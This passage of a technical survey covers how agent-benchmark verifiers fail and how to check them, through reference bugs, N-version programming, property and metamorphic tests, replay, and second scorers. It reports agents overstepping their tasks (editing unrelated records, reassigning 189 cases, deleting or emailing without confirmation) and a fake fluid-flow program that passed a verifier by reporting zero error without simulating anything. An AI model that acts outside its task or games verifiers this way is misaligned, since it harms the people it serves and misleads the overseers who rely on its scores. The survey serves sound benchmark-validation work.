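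Rerunning a reference implementation does not reveal errors in its own code. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, includes questions about how much of each asset a debtor can protect from creditors. In one case, a married couple owns a car worth $48,900, and the benchmark's own data allow them to protect $30,000 by combining two exemptions of $15,000. The reference program applies the exemption only once and gives the maximum as $15,000. Xiao and Cai reran the program on 300 records and reproduced every published answer, including this incorrect one, because they used the same code that had generated the answers. Replaying a reference solution in a fresh environment has the same weakness. If a shop's return tool fails to update the stock list, the list will be wrong in both the reference state and the agent's state.

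The fault in OpenExempt was discovered because a later program in the benchmark, which can apply the exemption twice, protects more than the supposed maximum in 33 of 100 records. The benchmark also gives models the faulty maxima as steps already solved. Xiao and Cai tested the effect on 69 adapted tasks. Haiku answered 50 correctly with the published steps, 68 with revised steps, and all 69 with no steps. The other two models' scores changed little, so a faulty reference can also distort comparisons between models given the same wrong information.

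A program can also produce the right answer through incorrect logic. DeonticBench includes a tax case in which Alice supports her father, and the law grants an exemption of 2,000 dollars for each of them. The reference program counts the father twice and Alice not at all, so it arrives at the correct total of 4,000 dollars, but it would give no exemption to a taxpayer with no dependants. Xiao and Cai found discrepancies in 20 of 618 reference programs, although the benchmark's scorer accepted the output of all 618. An author who wants to generate new variants therefore needs to test the program on many inputs besides the one whose answer is known.

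A correct reference is of little use if the scorer misreads the agent's answer. The scorer for a tax task in LegalBench deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and rejects it. It also rejects every answer when the correct amount is zero. When Xiao and Cai fixed both faults, three models' scores rose from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

Some labeling problems can be found without knowing the policy, by grouping records with identical inputs and looking for conflicting answers. PolicyGuardBench, which asks whether a summary of an agent's run violates a policy, has 279 groups with conflicting answers. A system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 labels in the stricter version's test set. This check doesn't show which labels are wrong, or whether the summaries left out the detail that separated the cases.

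Xiao and Cai chose benchmarks they could inspect, relied on language models for much of the review, and consulted no legal or tax experts. Their counts therefore show how references fail, but are not an error rate for benchmarks in general.

### Differential testing and N-version programming

Rerunning a program repeats its faults, so an author can write a second program and compare the two programs' results, a method called differential testing. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes its use on C compilers. A generator writes random C programs, several compilers process each one, and the tester examines any case where the results differ. One compiler rejected the valid expression `1==1==1`, and another crashed on the number `1E1000`. The method needs no stored answers, so it can run millions of tests with little effort. However, a difference is not always a fault,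 because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler.

For the shop, two people could each write a refund program from the policy and run both on thousands of random orders. Suppose one program applies the 10% rule to each opened item and the other applies it to the whole refund if any item is opened. The programs will agree when the returned items are all opened or all unopened, and disagree on mixed orders such as O-17. Someone then has to reread the policy and decide whether a program is wrong or the policy is ambiguous.

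Even if both programs agree, they may share a mistake. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from N-version programming, a technique for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

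*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared their outputs with those of a "gold" program, a reference implementation that had already been through several million tests. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs.

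If version i fails with probability pᵢ and failures are independent, the probability that two or more versions fail on the same input is

1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ ∏_{j≠i}(1 − pⱼ).

The second term is the probability that no version fails, and the third is the probability that exactly one does. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that the students' failure rates imply about 127 shared failures in a million tests. Knight and Leveson counted 1,255, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. Four programmers had compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results at limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero.

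Supporters of the technique criticized the experiment, and the two researchers replied. Coding agents have since made it easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to agents built on 23 models and had them write versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance test. If these had failed independently, about 115 shared failures would be expected in a million tests, but there were 429. Changing the programming language seems to help little. Shape of Code finds 424 to 426 shared failures within each language, against predictions of 6 for Pascal and Rust and 57 for Python. The similar totals suggest that the same few hundred inputs cause failures in all three languages.

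The two studies disagree about what caused the shared failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson, who used a specification already corrected in an earlier experiment, blame gaps in the students' understanding of geometry and numerical analysis. Both causes could affect a benchmark. A clearer policy would remove ambiguity, but two authors could still make the same mistake on a difficult rule. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the versions were developed would do little to reduce correlated failures.

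Majority voting still helps. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 versions, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed. A second or third reference program is therefore worth writing, especially now that agents can do it cheaply. But Knight and Leveson warn against accepting a test output as correct because two versions agree. Disagreement between two reference programs is good evidence of a problem, but their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it would be if their errors were independent.

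### Agreement among the agents' own solutions

Once several models have attempted a benchmark, its developers can compare many independent solutions with the reference. Liu, Dai and colleagues made this comparison in September 2026 while building ReviveBench (*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, 2026). In ten of its tasks, agents repair scientific software that no longer runs. In the other thirteen, they write engines such as a circuit simulator or an accounting system from a specification. Hidden verifiers compare the results with the original software, established tools or purpose-built reference implementations.

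Liu and colleagues recorded 28 defects in the verifiers while building and auditing the suite. Of these, 24 caused verifiers to reject correct work and two caused them to accept incorrect work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. False rejection may be less than twelve times as common as false acceptance, because researchers are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass.

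Several defects in references were found when separate models gave the same "wrong" answer. In an accounting task, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which had applied a scale factor that the specification never defined. In another task, a simulated industrial controller, three models produced identical logs in which events came one cycle earlier than in the reference. The reference contradicted a worked example in its own specification. Earlier checks had missed this because they compared the reference program with expected answers that the same program had generated.

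In one geometry task, four solutions agreed on an area that differed from the reference, but the reference was correct. The program that generated the answers had repaired a self-intersecting polygon before measuring it, while the grading code had not, so the two measured different shapes. Because separately written programs often share mistakes, an author should treat agreement among models as a reason to inspect the task, and should not replace the reference by majority vote.

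Liu and colleagues also introduced an "achievability probe", which solves every case by the method that the specification prescribes and records the resulting error. Authors commonly confirm that the reference implementation passes the verifier, but this does not show that an agent following the specification can pass, because the reference may use a more accurate method or share an assumption with the grading code. The probe revealed four tolerances that the prescribed methods could not meet, and led the researchers to delete one case. The equivalent for a tool-use task is to complete it with only the request, the policy and the tools that the agent has. This will reveal, for example, if the reference rounds each refund to the nearest dollar when the policy doesn't mention rounding.

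The two false acceptances had different causes. One verifier gave full marks to any solution that got at least 90% of its cases right, so 12 correct circuit designs out of 13 were enough, even when the thirteenth was provably wrong. The other verifier, for a fluid-flow task, read an error measure from the agent's output instead of calculating it. A 134-line program that copied the formulas from the specification, ran no simulation and reported an error of zero received full marks after the researchers renamed one output field. They withdrew an earlier claim that the task had shown agents writing real solvers. The three strongest models had written real solvers, but the verifier had not required them to.

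When a program generates the reference answers, Liu and colleagues recommend working out a few expected answers by hand from the specification and storing them beside the program. For the shop, a person could use the policy to work out that the refund for order O-17 is 69 dollars, then add an order of only final-sale items, where the refund is zero, and an order with two opened items. If someone copied these answers from the program's output instead, the test would pass even if the program were wrong.

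## Checking properties instead of exact answers

A benchmark author who cannot specify the exact correct outcome can often specify conditions that every correct outcome must meet. For example, a refund cannot exceed what the customer paid, and issuing it should not alter anyone else's order. Programmers call such conditions properties, and a verifier can check them without a stored answer.

### From random testing to an agent's final state

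Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced the best-known tool for property-based testing, written for the programming language Haskell. The tester writes each property as a function that returns true or false. QuickCheck then tries it on 100 random inputs and prints a counterexample if one turns up. For a function that reverses a list, Claessen and Hughes give three laws:

- Reversing a one-item list leaves it unchanged.
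- Reversing two joined lists gives the same result as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order.
- Reversing a list twice restores it.

Only true reversal satisfies both of the first two laws. The first and third do not determine the function, because a function that returns every list unchanged also satisfies them. The strength of a set of properties therefore depends more on which properties it contains than on how many.

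For a tool-use task, a property is a condition on the initial state, the final state and, where necessary, the trajectory. The verifier passes a run if all the properties hold. QuickCheck tests a program on many inputs, but an agent's run produces only one outcome, so the verifier evaluates each property once. A faulty method may therefore satisfy a property on this input even if it would violate it on another.

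### Five kinds of property

Required changes are the effects that the user asked for. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes following each tool action with a read-only check that returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is for systems where a change takes time to appear, since a verifier that reads the database too early would fail a correct run. An incomplete check may pass a run that only partly succeeded, such as one that refunds an item but leaves it listed as sold.

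Forbidden changes, or collateral damage, are changes to anything the task gave the agent no reason to touch. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, tested nine models on 20 tasks in EnterpriseOps-Gym, a simulated company with customer-service and IT departments. In the main task, the agent has to stop and wait for a board to approve a change. The benchmark's own verifier checked only whether a related incident had been reopened and whether the change still had the right status. Khurdi instead compared the whole database before and after each run and checked the differences against a list of permitted changes rather than a target state.

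Three models that Khurdi had kept out of development caused damage in 20 runs of this task, and the original verifier passed 18 of those runs. The agents edited other fields, such as the description or the implementation plan. Some of these edits, such as an extra work note, seem mild, and the number of runs counted as damaging depends on which edits the list permits. But in another task, one run reassigned 189 cases outside the request. Zhu and colleagues likewise recommend in their checklist that benchmark authors check irrelevant state as well as relevant state.

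Conservation rules concern quantities that must balance or stay within a limit. In a shop, the items returned and the items kept must add up to the items ordered. *Agents as Software* (2026) points out that actions that are each valid can together break a global limit, such as a budget. A refund limit therefore has to apply to the total, because three refunds of 40 dollars for O-17 would each look acceptable but would come to 120 dollars, more than the 100 dollars the customer paid.

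Checking ordering rules usually requires the trajectory as well as the final state. *Small agents should know what their tools do* shows how to write such rules once for a whole suite. In its test environment, EffectWorld, every tool declares whether it only computes, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. The verifier uses these declarations to check that the customer confirmed each irreversible action and that the agent read a record before changing it. On one test set, it found that the small model Qwen3-4B, before any fine-tuning, deleted something or sent an email without confirmation 94 times. A record can change after the agent reads it, as *Agents as Software* notes, so a strict rule would require a fresh read.

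An operation f is idempotent if performing it twice leaves the same state as performing it once, so f(f(s)) = f(s) for any state s. Cancelling an order is normally idempotent, but issuing a refund may not be. The difference matters when a call times out and the agent doesn't know whether it worked. *Small agents should know what their tools do* cites work by Li in which frontier agents repeated the write in 56 to 74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice. A suite can test for repeated writes by making a refund call time out after the refund has gone through, then checking that the customer received the money only once.

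Checking similar properties can expose faults in the environment before any agent uses it. *StateForge* (2026), a method for generating training environments, runs sequences of tools and checks that reads leave the state unchanged, that writes stay within their declared scope, and that invalid arguments produce an explicit error. It discards environments whose faults it cannot repair.

### A property set for O-17

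Suppose the customer asks to return the headphones and the cable. An author might write these properties:

| Kind | Property |
|---|---|
| Required change | The headphones and the cable each have a refund above zero and the status "returned" |
| Forbidden change | The shirt's record and everything outside O-17 stay the same |
| Conservation | No item's total refund exceeds what the customer paid for it |
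| Ordering | The agent looks up the order and the policy before issuing the first refund |
| Idempotence | No item has more than one refund |

The set rejects a refund that includes the shirt, a second refund for the cable, and a run that damages another order. But it accepts a run in which the agent omits the 10% deduction and refunds 60 + 15 = 75 dollars. Neither refund exceeds the price, nothing else has changed, and the agent may well have read the policy even though it didn't apply it.

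The set would accept any refund from one cent to 60 dollars for the headphones and from one cent to 15 dollars for the cable. That makes 6,000 × 1,500 = 9 million combinations, of which only 54 and 15 dollars is correct. The author could add that an opened item must get back less than its price, but this rejects a total of 75 dollars and still accepts 74.99. To reject every wrong amount for the headphones, the property has to require a refund of exactly 90% of the price, which is already part of a reference implementation.

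### Sets that are too loose, too tight or contradictory

Let Aᵢ be the outcomes that satisfy property i. The verifier accepts their intersection,

A = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ.

A set of properties is too loose if A, the set of outcomes that satisfy all of them, contains an incorrect outcome. It is too tight if A leaves out a correct one, and contradictory if A is empty, in which case every run fails. Adding a property can shrink A but never enlarge it, so it may prevent false acceptances but cause false rejections.

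The O-17 set could be too loose and too tight at once. In a shop where the return tool also updates a stock list, the rule that nothing outside O-17 may change would fail every correct run. *StateForge* avoids this by including such updates in each tool's declared scope. If the author instead kept the rule and also required the stock count to rise by one for each returned item, the two rules would contradict each other, although each looks reasonable alone.

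Mistakes like this are common even among experts. Claessen and Hughes tested their own program for matching logical expressions and found errors in their properties but none in the program. They had assumed that applying a substitution twice always gives the same result as applying it once, which is false if the substitution refers to itself. Getting the properties right perhaps took more work than writing the program.

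An agent can sometimes prove that a set is faulty. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, present 43 software repositories in which agents have to prove, in the proof-checking language Lean, that the code meets 2,705 specifications. In the main mode, the agents write the code too. Each specification is a property of the implementation, for example that a new bank account starts with a balance of zero. Vero also has an audit mechanism, which accepts a proof of any of three faults:

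1. The reference implementation violates at least one specification.
2. No implementation can satisfy a particular specification S, or ¬∃ impl: S(impl).
3. Every specification in a group is satisfiable alone, but no implementation satisfies them all.

Lean checks the proof, so no one has to take the agent's word that a task is impossible. While building Vero, Ye and colleagues confirmed 38 faulty specifications in nine repositories, and six groups of specifications that contradicted one another. One contradiction concerned Base64, which represents binary data as text and uses "=" as padding. One specification required a function to return a special value for "=", while another required the function to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the character table, a range that includes "=". Reviewers had missed the contradiction, which Ye and colleagues fixed by exempting "=" from the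 second specification.

Of the 38 faulty specifications, 17 lacked a necessary condition, such as a requirement that two inputs have the same length. The first attempt to fix four of these specifications was also unsound, and a second auditing agent rejected it. After the final repair, Ye and colleagues proved that the reference implementation met the new versions.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the audit cannot show specifications to be correct or complete. A set that is too loose is easy to satisfy, so there is no contradiction to prove. In a repository for matching workers to jobs at the lowest cost, the reference uses an efficient 409-line algorithm. Three of the four model configurations replaced it with a program that tries every possible assignment. This program met all 19 specifications, none of which mentioned speed, but it would be far too slow for practical use.

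Designers of tool-use benchmarks rarely write properties in a form that Lean can check, but they can rule out contradictions more simply by finding one run that passes every check. If several correct runs pass after taking different routes to different acceptable states, that is some evidence that the properties are not too strict either.

### Hand-written assertions in AppWorld

AppWorld, a benchmark that Trivedi and colleagues published in 2024, applies this approach on a large scale. *ProST* (2025), a study that trains small models on AppWorld, describes the benchmark's design. The engine simulates nine everyday applications, including Gmail, Amazon and Venmo, with 457 callable functions and 101 database tables. The agent works by writing code and is free to choose how it completes each of the 750 tasks. For each task, people wrote assertions about the final database. All of them must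 hold, and they also catch unintended changes.

This took a lot of work to build. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) report writing about 60,000 lines of code for the engine, 40,000 for the benchmark and 1,800 unit tests over 14 months. The benchmark code averages about 53 lines per task and presumably includes the assertions. The unit tests exercise 98% of the engine's code. They would reveal a payment function that fails to save a payment, but not an assertion that accepts the wrong payment.

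AppWorld groups its tasks into 250 scenarios, each containing variants of the same request, and also reports the share of scenarios in which the agent passes every variant. This provides some of the benefit of testing many inputs, as QuickCheck does, because a faulty method that satisfies the assertions on one variant may fail on another. The best system that *ProST* built from Qwen models completed 42.3% of the ordinary test tasks but only 26.8% of the scenarios. Some of that gap will be due to ordinary inconsistency between runs.

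### Metamorphic relations

A property can also relate the outputs for several related inputs, and is then called a metamorphic relation. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) traces the idea to a 1998 report by Chen, Cheung and Yiu. The tester runs a program on a source input, changes the input in a known way, runs the program again, and checks whether the output has changed as expected. One relation can check any number of generated tests. But *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) stresses that satisfying the relation is only a necessary condition for correctness. A violation indicates a fault even when the right output is unknown, but a pass does not show that either output is right.

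For a shop whose deductions are all percentages, multiplying every price by ten should multiply the refund by ten:

refund(10 × prices) = 10 × refund(prices).

The author can test this by giving the agent the same request in two copies of the shop. The table shows the refund that each of four calculation methods would produce.

| Method | Original prices | Prices × 10 | Relation holds? |
|---|---|---|---|
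| 10% off the opened headphones (correct) | 69 | 690 | Yes |
| No deduction | 75 | 750 | Yes |
| 10% off both items | 67.50 | 675 | Yes |
| 6 dollars off the opened headphones | 69 | 744 | No |

The 75-dollar error passes again, as would any method that multiplies each price by a fixed rate. The relation does catch an agent that always deducts 6 dollars, a mistake that comparison with a stored answer of 69 would miss. Metamorphic relations and exact answers can therefore catch different mistakes.

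To catch a missing deduction, the author has to vary the fact it depends on. If the headphones are unopened in the second copy, the refund should rise from 69 to 75 dollars. An agent that never applies the deduction refunds 75 dollars both times, which violates the rule that an unopened item gets a larger refund than an opened one. This rule doesn't specify the deduction rate, so the author can write it without knowing the rate, but an agent that wrongly deducts 20% would also pass.

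*ReliabilityBench* (2026) adapts the idea to agents by comparing final states instead of outputs. Two descriptions of a task form a pair if they should lead to the same state, whatever steps the agent takes. For example, "Return the headphones and the cable" could be paired with "return everything in O-17 except the shirt". If the final states differ in a way that matters, at least one run is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agents also vary from run to run, so a single mismatch doesn't show that the wording caused the difference.

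Paraphrasing a request can cause false alarms, since the paraphrase may change the meaning. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models and inspected 937 violations by hand, of which about 62% were real faults. Those tests compared text. The share of real faults should be higher when tests compare database records, though a bad paraphrase would still cause false alarms.

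### Choosing inputs that can reveal a fault

Checking a property, or even comparing with an exact reference, can't catch a fault that the test inputs never expose. KernelBench asks models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor. It uses fuzz testing, comparing each kernel with a reference implementation on random inputs. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that the input generator varied the numbers in the arrays but never the arrays' shapes or their layout in memory, so kernels that worked for only one shape and layout could pass. They re-examined kernels from an earlier study and found that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

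The values chosen as test inputs can also fail to expose a wrong program. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. If every random input is negative, a program that always returns zero passes.

Claessen and Hughes had a similar problem. When they tested insertion into a sorted list, 43% of the random cases used an empty list. In their expression-matching program, over 95% of the relevant cases were trivial, and they describe the result as a "false sense of security". A purpose-built generator reduced the trivial share to 20–25%. They recommend always looking at the distribution of each test's actual cases.

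Suppose the shop's generator creates two-item returns in which each item independently has a 10% chance of being opened. Then 0.9² = 81% of the returns contain no opened item, and an agent that never applies the deduction gets all of those right. The author should deliberately generate every combination of opened, unopened and final-sale items, and vary the prices within each.

### When to add a reference

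Checking properties is enough when every outcome that meets them is acceptable. If a user asks for any free room for six people on Tuesday afternoon, the verifier can check that there is one new booking at the right time, that the room holds six, that the booking overlaps no other, and that nothing else has changed. Checking properties is also enough when only one outcome can meet them, as with the first two laws of list reversal. It is especially useful when an answer is hard to compute but easy to check. Constructing a timetable without clashes may take a long search, but one pass through the entries can confirm that it has none.

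A task also needs a reference answer when a policy or calculation makes only one of many plausible values correct. For O-17, the author can take the $54 and $15 amounts from the reference formula and use properties to check the shirt, the rest of the database and the order of the lookups. The reference and the property checks can give different results. If an agent refunds the headphones in two payments of $50 and $4, the total matches the formula but the split breaks the rule of one refund per item. The author then has to decide whether the policy forbids split payments or the rule should limit only the total.

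## Re-executing the agent's run independently

A verifier can have a correct reference solution and a good set of properties and still return the wrong verdict, for example because it read the database at the wrong moment. To find such errors, a benchmark author has to repeat part of the evaluation independently. For order O-17, where the correct refund is 69 dollars, the author could rerun the agent's recorded tool calls in a fresh copy of the shop. The author could also work out the refund from the policy and the item records without the shop's tools, or write a second scorer and apply it to the stored runs.

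| Practice | Errors it can catch | Errors it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recorded calls | A database that something else has altered; an invented tool result | Faults in the tools, the reference solution and the comparison |
| Recomputing the answer | A tool that miscalculates; a wrong stored answer | Wrong source data; a misread rule |
| Re-scoring with a second scorer | Coding mistakes and leniency in the first scorer | Missing or false records; mistakes in the task's description |

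None of these practices involves running the agent again, since a new run may go differently and would be little help in checking the verdict on the old one. Even a change of graphics driver can alter the outcome. In *AGIBenchmark*, a suite of everyday, office and technical tasks, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe eleven runs that were accidentally repeated with the same random seed. The three pairs from the same server were identical token for token. The other eight pairs, each run under two driver versions, all differed, and in five of them the score changed or one run missed a correction that the other received.

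### Replaying the recorded calls

Replay has five steps:

1. While the agent works, the harness records the name, arguments and result of every tool call.
2. After the run, the verifier builds a new environment from the task's initial state.
3. It makes the recorded calls there in their original order, without a model.
4. It compares each new result with the recorded one.
5. It compares the final state with the target state, using the projection ρ to drop differences that don't matter.

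For O-17, the replay should return the same order and policy as before and leave refunds of 54 and 15 dollars. If the record shows a successful return of the cable but the replay produces an error, either the record is incomplete or the two environments differ. The author has to find out which before trusting the verdict. Matching results are good evidence that the two states match, but Chen points out that they are not proof. For instance, replaying an order lookup would not reveal a difference in the stock list.

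τ²-bench grades its runs by replay. According to Chen, it runs the recorded trajectory and the reference actions in newly built environments, so leftover changes in the live database cannot affect the verdict. Faults in the tools can still go unnoticed. In the original version of τ²-bench's banking domain, a tool for reporting interest discrepancies saves nothing, because the database has no table for the reports. The scores do not reveal this, since the same code builds both the expected and the actual database. An agent that never filed the report would leave the same database as one that did.

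Replay can also go wrong when the environment behaves differently the second time, for instance because time has passed. Chen cites a July 2026 bug report in which a time-dependent tool result crashed τ²-bench's evaluator on two banking tasks. Less obviously, if the shop accepts returns for 30 days and the author replays O-17 two months later, the return tool will reject a return that it originally accepted. The environment therefore needs a simulated clock that the verifier can set to the time of the original run.

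Random identifiers cause a similar problem. Suppose the return tool creates return R-731 and the agent passes that number to a payment tool. If the replay creates R-502 instead, the recorded payment call refers to a return that does not exist. Applying ρ at the end is too late to fix that call. The author can either replace old identifiers with new ones during the replay or make the environment generate the same identifiers each time. *SciAgentGym* uses fixed random seeds and gives each task its own isolated copy of the environment.

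The hardest case is a tool that saves a change and then reports an error. Suppose the cable's return goes through but the connection times out, so the agent receives an error. In a replay without the timeout, the same call succeeds. A strict replay, which requires every result to match, would reject the run even though the customer was refunded. A lax replay, which ignores mismatched messages, would accept it. But if the original call had timed out before saving anything, the lax replay would still create the refund and pass an agent whose customer received nothing. Chen cites an October 2026 report of both grading errors in τ²-bench. A benchmark author can avoid them by reproducing the recorded fault at the same point in the replay, or by comparing the replayed final state with a snapshot of the original.

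### Replaying calls that only read data

*VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) applies replay to tasks that ask for information. These tasks leave no changed state to compare, so the evaluator checks what the agent's calls return. The benchmark has more than 8,000 functions for querying databases in 62 domains, and some tasks also need a document search. The tools run locally on fixed databases, so the same call should always give the same result.

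A submission to IBM's *VAKRA* contains the agent's answer and the names and arguments of its tool calls, but not their results. In an example from the code repository, the question is how many teams played in the 2018 hockey playoffs. One call fetches the teams, another counts them, and the answer is 16. The evaluator has to make both calls itself to get their results, so an agent cannot pass by inventing a tool result.

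The evaluation then has up to three stages:

1. A program pools the results of the replayed calls and checks whether they contain all the information in the ground truth. If this is unclear, for example because of formatting, a language model decides.
2. If the run passes, the language model judges whether the final answer is correct and supported by the tool results.
3. If the task restricts which sources the agent may use, a program checks that it used no forbidden ones.

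Pooling the results allows agents to take different routes to the same information. It also means that a correct answer from memory fails, because no tool call returned the evidence. In the first stage, a mistaken call does no harm if other calls return the required information, and an agent that retrieves far too much can pass. IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* therefore overstates what this stage does when it describes the replay as a way to verify "every intermediate step".

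The repository also describes the evaluation as deterministic, which is accurate for the tool results. However, a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, makes some of the decisions in the first stage and all of them in the second. Naik and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0, which reduces random variation in its judgments but does not make them correct.

### How τ-bench's scorer contaminated the database

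Chen used replay to correct thousands of wrong verdicts on τ-bench. τ-bench's scoring function works out the right final state for a task by resetting the database, running the reference solution and computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the database's contents. It never restores the agent's version of the database.

This fault does not affect the first score the function returns, because the function takes the fingerprint of the agent's database before the reset. τ-bench's own agent program uses only that first score. Chen's harness, however, scored each run separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the result of the reference solution, so the harness compared the reference with itself. An agent that said goodbye without changing anything would pass the database check, even on a task that required a change.

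Other developers had publicly reported the side effects in May and September 2026. Chen measured the consequences on 4,320 runs, in which four agents attempted 30 retail tasks with different simulated customers. The provider did not offer fixed seeds or permanent model versions, so Chen could not repeat the runs and instead replayed the recorded calls in a clean database.

Chen replayed the agent's calls from a trace that the agent's own program had saved, rather than from the environment's list of actions, because the scoring function also adds the reference solution's calls to that list. An audit that Chen cites found such additions in 1,523 of 2,334 airline records in a public archive of agent runs. In 58 records, the list contained a complete reference solution although the agent had made no tool calls.

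Two checks support the replay's accuracy. All 33,402 tool results matched the originals character for character. The replay also reproduced all the original verdicts for another 137 runs, which had stopped at the step limit without going through the faulty code.

The number of runs that passed the database check fell from 4,194 to 2,883. Overall success, which also requires certain text in the agent's replies, fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. In all, 1,244 runs changed from success to failure and none changed the other way, as expected if the harness had been reading the reference solution's state.

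| Agent | Original success | Corrected success |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% |

In the corrected results, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place to third, 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 15.6 points). Its original lead of 0.3 points was too small to be meaningful, so the fault had mainly hidden a real difference. The top two agents are still too close to separate.

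The errors also varied across tasks. The median task lost 19.1 percentage points and nine of the 30 lost more than 40, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not have corrected the errors.

The corrected figure of 65.5% may still be too high. The replay used the same tools, reference solutions and text check as before, and the text check accepts a required number even inside a longer one, such as 69 inside 690. To prevent the contamination, Chen recommends an automatic test that the environment still holds the agent's final state after scoring. This test caught the fault when Chen deliberately reintroduced it.

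Benchmark authors can make this kind of correction possible by publishing the recorded calls in a form that an outside program can run, along with a way to reset the database. Chen tried to extend the wider audit to AppWorld but could not reconstruct the reference final states from its call logs, because AppWorld creates those states only inside its own run loop.

### Recomputing the answer

Replay cannot reveal a tool's calculation errors. Suppose the shop offers a refund calculator that omits the 10% deduction. The agent reports 75 dollars, and the replay also returns 75 dollars, but calculating the refund directly from the item records and the policy gives 69 dollars. The agent had good reason to trust the calculator, so failing it would be unfair, and the author should treat the disagreement as a possible fault in the task.

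AGIBenchmark's scorers compute each expected outcome from the original data and the final rules, without calling the tools' code. In one task, the agent has to buy a compatible monitor, stand and docking station at the lowest total price. The scorer checks every permitted combination and accepts any that ties for cheapest. In a data-cleaning task, the scorer applies the agent's proposed changes to the original table and compares every cell with the expected result.

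Before collecting data, Zhu and colleagues also completed each of the 24 tasks with the agents' ordinary tools and confirmed that the scorer accepted the result. The tools and the separate calculation therefore match on at least one full solution to each task, but they might still differ on sequences of steps that the team did not test.

Recomputing the answer does not help if the source data are wrong or the author has misunderstood a rule. If the order record gives the wrong price for the headphones, both calculations will use it. The N-version experiments showed that separately written programs can share mistakes. A matching answer also does not show whether the agent did the work or guessed, so AGIBenchmark separately checks the evidence for each agent's report.

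### AGIBenchmark's second scorer

Zhu and colleagues ran fifteen open-weight models on AGIBenchmark, in 1,080 runs. Each model attempted every task under several conditions. For half of the tasks, one of these conditions included a tool reply that left it unclear whether an action had taken effect. The scorer checks whether the agent reached the goal, whether it followed any rules about how to do so, and whether the evidence supports the agent's report, then combines these results into a joint verdict.

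Two of the people running the models were to write a second scorer. When they had not done so by 26 November 2026, the project's coordinator gave the job to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code worked from the task cards (the written specifications), the tasks' data, the final states and the event logs. It did not read the original scoring functions, and Zhu and colleagues froze its code before comparing any results.

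The two scorers agreed on the goal and the joint verdict in all 1,080 runs, on the rules in 1,079, and on the evidence in 1,069. The team resolved the twelve disagreements by consulting the task cards.

| Task | Runs | Cause of the disagreement | Scorer at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning meeting notes into tasks | 1 | The agent changed a protected item and changed it back, and the scorer compared only the final state | Second |
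| Checking conflicting sources | 1 | The agent omitted some answers, which the scorer wrongly counted as an evidence failure | Second |
| Ordering office chairs | 7 | The agents gave reasons that were true for an outdated quantity, and the scorer judged them by the final quantity | Second |
| Ordering office chairs | 1 | The report described a cheaper quote as more expensive, and the scorer accepted it | Original |
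| Reviewing expenses | 2 | An earlier decision cited a policy clause that did not apply, and the scorer accepted it | Original |

Zhu and colleagues corrected the second scorer for the first nine runs and adopted its stricter verdict for the other three. Those three runs had already failed on the goal or the rules, and only one reported summary changed, with one model's evidence score falling from 23 to 22 out of 24 tasks.

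The twelve disagreements had five causes, three in the second scorer and two in the original. If the team had trusted the second scorer without checking, it would have introduced more errors than it removed.

The near-perfect agreement is less impressive than it looks because many of the runs were clear failures. The agent missed the goal in 654 of the 930 runs to which all three checks apply. Two scorers can easily agree that an agent failed if it never placed an order.

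The second scorer was also only partly independent. Claude Code had helped build the tasks and the original scorers. Before writing the new scorer, it had seen how many runs passed each task, and during the work it saw one run's original score. The task data it read included the code of some reference solutions and the answers to one task. For software tasks, both scorers ran the agents' code in the same restricted program. Zhu and colleagues disclose all of this and describe the work as an implementation check, not an external or fully blinded replication.

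### Degrees of independence

Two checks are independent only to the extent that they don't share sources of error. Suppose the task card for O-17 gives the opened-item deduction as 15%, but the shop's policy says 10%. Replay would reproduce the agent's refund correctly but compare it with the wrong target, 66 dollars. A second scorer based on the same card would use the same target, even if a stranger wrote the scorer. Only someone who checked the card against the policy would find the mistake.

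The useful degree of independence therefore depends on the likely fault:

- Running the same scorer on a replayed state can reveal that something altered the original database.
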